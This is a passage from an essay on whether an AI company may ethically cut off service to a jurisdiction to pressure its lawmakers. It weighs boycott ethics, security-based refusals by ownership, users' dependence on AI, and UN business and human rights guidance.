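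3. Formal democratic politics has not already dealt with the issue.
4. A suitably representative and deliberative process guides the pressure.
5. That process produces standards and arguments on which legislators could later build.
6. The campaign aims to make people aware of the issue and, if necessary, to get it onto the legislative agenda.

The invented provider fails the third condition because the legislature has already debated the issue and passed a law. It probably fails the fourth as well, since a few executives would make the decision. Hussain made an exception for plainly unjust laws such as apartheid, but a law that a company merely finds burdensome would clearly not qualify.

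Barry and MacDonald (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what Hussain called vigilantism. In Matsuo's account, they argue that market pressure, unlike a bribe, does not directly corrupt the political process, and that Hussain idealises formal politics. Companies already shape legislation by lobbying, donating and advertising, and an organised boycott may be one of the few ways consumers can push back. A campaign that asks a factory to exceed the legal minimum on safety does not overturn any law. Barry and MacDonald still expect boycotters to check their facts, watch for differences in power and hold back when their evidence is poor.

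Their reply defends many consumer boycotts, but it counts against the hypothetical provider, which belongs to the group whose influence they want consumers to offset. The provider can already lobby, donate and advertise, and refusing service would give it another way to oppose a law that a legislature had passed.

Fink and Schubert object that Hussain's rules depend on motive. The six conditions don't apply to people who shop for price and quality, however much their choices change society, so a boycotter could avoid the conditions by acting for selfish reasons instead. The same would be true of technology firms. Bluesky seems to have withdrawn from Mississippi mainly because of cost, but its users there lost the service just as they would have in a boycott.

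Customers need notice and refunds whatever the firm's motive for refusing them. But the motive matters, because only a firm that boycotts makes its customers' access depend on how legislators vote.

### Stricter tests for companies

Hussain wrote about consumers. Lechterman and colleagues adapt the ethics of war to boycotts and set a higher standard for companies:

- The cause must be critically important, such as widespread human rights violations.
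- The boycott must be very likely to work.
- The company must minimise harm to bystanders and be ready to compensate anyone it seriously harms.
- It must have ruled out less coercive methods.
- It must publish reasonable demands and say clearly what would end the boycott.

They give several reasons for this strictness. Companies have far more resources than individuals, and their executives can take political positions without consulting shareholders or staff. The more people in a place depend on a company, the more concessions it can extract. Here they are thinking particularly of companies' threats to boycott US states. They also worry that companies will threaten places whose officials are trying to regulate them and will present a commercial interest as a moral one, which is very nearly what the invented provider would be doing.

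Even so, they do not rule out corporate boycotts of democracies. If a government is doing something egregiously unjust and democratic efforts at reform have failed, they think a boycott becomes easier to defend and could even be a duty. They cite the anti-apartheid movement, but the studies of company withdrawals from South Africa make it doubtful that those exits would have met the requirement that a boycott be very likely to work. Applied strictly, that requirement could rule out boycotts that most people admire.

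### Whom does the security argument justify refusing?

Anthropic's main argument for its ownership rule is that China can compel the companies it controls. This is a different kind of argument because it does not depend on the customer having done anything wrong. It justifies refusing people whom a government could force to pass on something valuable.

A large company with a Chinese parent fits that description quite well. The parent can give it orders, and it may have the engineers and money to ask a model millions of questions and train a competing model on the answers.

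Nationality is a poor guide to whom a government can compel and what those people could give it. Supporters of a nationality test could cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges citizens as well as organisations to support intelligence work. But a Chinese student in Auckland with a $20 subscription can obtain very little that the Chinese government could not buy through a relay service. China could pressure the student by threatening relatives at home, but it could do the same to a New Zealand citizen with family in Shanghai, whom a nationality test would admit.

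The ownership test is better but still crude, because it also excludes firms with no use for a copied model, such as the Berlin shop owned by an ordinary Shanghai retailer. A provider could let the shop keep its account by refusing Chinese-owned firms only above a certain volume of requests, much as the Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips applies only above a threshold of computing power. Some companies would try to spread their requests over many accounts, but the transfer stations already do this under the present rule.

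None of this helps the invented provider, because no foreign government controls the state's residents and the provider does not consider them dangerous.

### How much do people depend on AI?

A refusal does more harm when people rely on the service and cannot replace it. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30. A study that year by OpenAI and academic economists estimated that about a tenth of the world's adults used ChatGPT and found that more than 70% of their messages were unrelated to work. Use was growing fastest in poorer countries. A block on a whole country would therefore mostly affect people who want advice, information or help with writing, many of whom could not easily pay for an alternative.

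Losing access to a service is a better test of whether people depend on it than how often they use it. Economists who studied Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT did not find a lasting collapse in programmers' output. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support workers and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by roughly 15%. When the assistant broke down, workers who had used it for some time kept part of the gain, apparently because they had learned from it.

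In both studies, people did the work themselves with advice from the tools. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, automated work stopped halfway through. Losing access to a model could do more harm to a company that has handed it whole tasks than to one whose staff consult it, and more to a hospital than to a travel app.

It also matters how many alternatives customers have. Customers found other models quickly in June. But Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, together accounted for about 88% of business spending on language model APIs. If one of them left a place, most customers there would be inconvenienced, but if all three left, many would have to accept a weaker model or run one themselves. A joint boycott would therefore put the most pressure on a government, but it would also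 do the most harm to residents and would probably be illegal.

Governments have begun to protect themselves by paying for their own models. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, and Swiss public institutions released an open model called Apertus the following month. In a 2025 survey by Bitkom, a German industry association, 78% of companies considered Germany too dependent on American cloud providers.

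A political refusal would be another argument for these projects. Residents of a democracy would probably gain from a domestic alternative that no foreign company could withdraw, but in an authoritarian country the government might censor it. A provider that uses its customers' dependence to apply political pressure also gives everyone else a reason to become less dependent, so the tactic is likely to get weaker each time a firm uses it.

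### What a responsible exit looks like

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the main international standard for companies in this position, though they are not legally binding. Under them, a company should first work out how it is connected to an abuse. If it causes or contributes to the harm, it should stop. If it is linked to the harm only through a customer or supplier, it should use its influence to prevent the harm, and try to gain more influence if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after assessing what harm leaving would do.

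The UN human rights office (OHCHR) explained how to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to whole countries in *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023). The International Chamber of Commerce's *ICC Guidance on Responsible Business in Challenging Contexts* (2024) also builds on the Guiding Principles and is for companies deciding whether to stay in a country in crisis.

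*Staying or Leaving Myanmar Part 2*, by the business and human rights think tank IHRB, points out that companies that leave may distance themselves from abuses while making them worse, if less careful firms take their place. The Norwegian telephone company Telenor sold its Myanmar business in 2022, after the army seized power. The new owners got its records of about 18 million customers, and activists feared that the army would get access to them. An AI provider, by contrast, can switch off a hosted model from abroad without selling anything to a local buyer. It can also let customers export their chat histories before deleting them.

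The Guiding Principles also call for complaints procedures that people can find, understand and trust. The Claude subscriber in New Zealand whose account was closed after a passport check got no explanation, and an appeal form is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the reason for the decision.

The Principles do not give firms general permission to leave a place in order to change its laws. They would support the hypothetical provider's withdrawal only if the law required the provider to take part in an abuse, such as reporting users who asked about abortion or handing over political opponents' chats. Leaving would then keep the provider from harming its own users, even if the legislature never changed the law.

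### Questions for the invented provider

The provider could still make its boycott more or less fair by the way it carried it out.

| Question | For the provider | Against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Does it give notice? | It could warn users months ahead and refund them | Its terms allow it to cut them off at once, and a shock might put more pressure on legislators |
| Is the demand specific? | It names one law and promises to return after repeal | It doesn't say whether an amendment would be enough |
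| Does it make exemptions? | It could keep serving hospitals, schools and disabled people who rely on the chatbot | It would have to check who qualifies, and could not exempt the law's opponents without asking about their politics |
| Can people appeal? | Neighbours blocked by mistake could prove their address | They would have to hand over documents, and residents who opposed the law would have no grounds for appeal |
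| Who bears the cost? | The provider loses revenue and could compensate users | Residents lose the service, while the legislators who voted for the law can switch to a rival |

Even if the provider did everything in the middle column, it would still lack a good enough cause for refusing service. It can obey the law at modest cost, and the law does not require it to harm anyone. It can also object in other ways, by lobbying, suing, or campaigning at the next election.

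The provider's best defense of a boycott is that the harm is small. Residents could open an account elsewhere in minutes, so the provider is hardly dominating anyone. But if residents can replace the chatbot that easily, they have little reason to complain to their legislators, and the boycott will probably fail. If they can't replace it, the boycott has a better chance of working, but taking the chatbot away from people who never voted for the law becomes much harder to justify.
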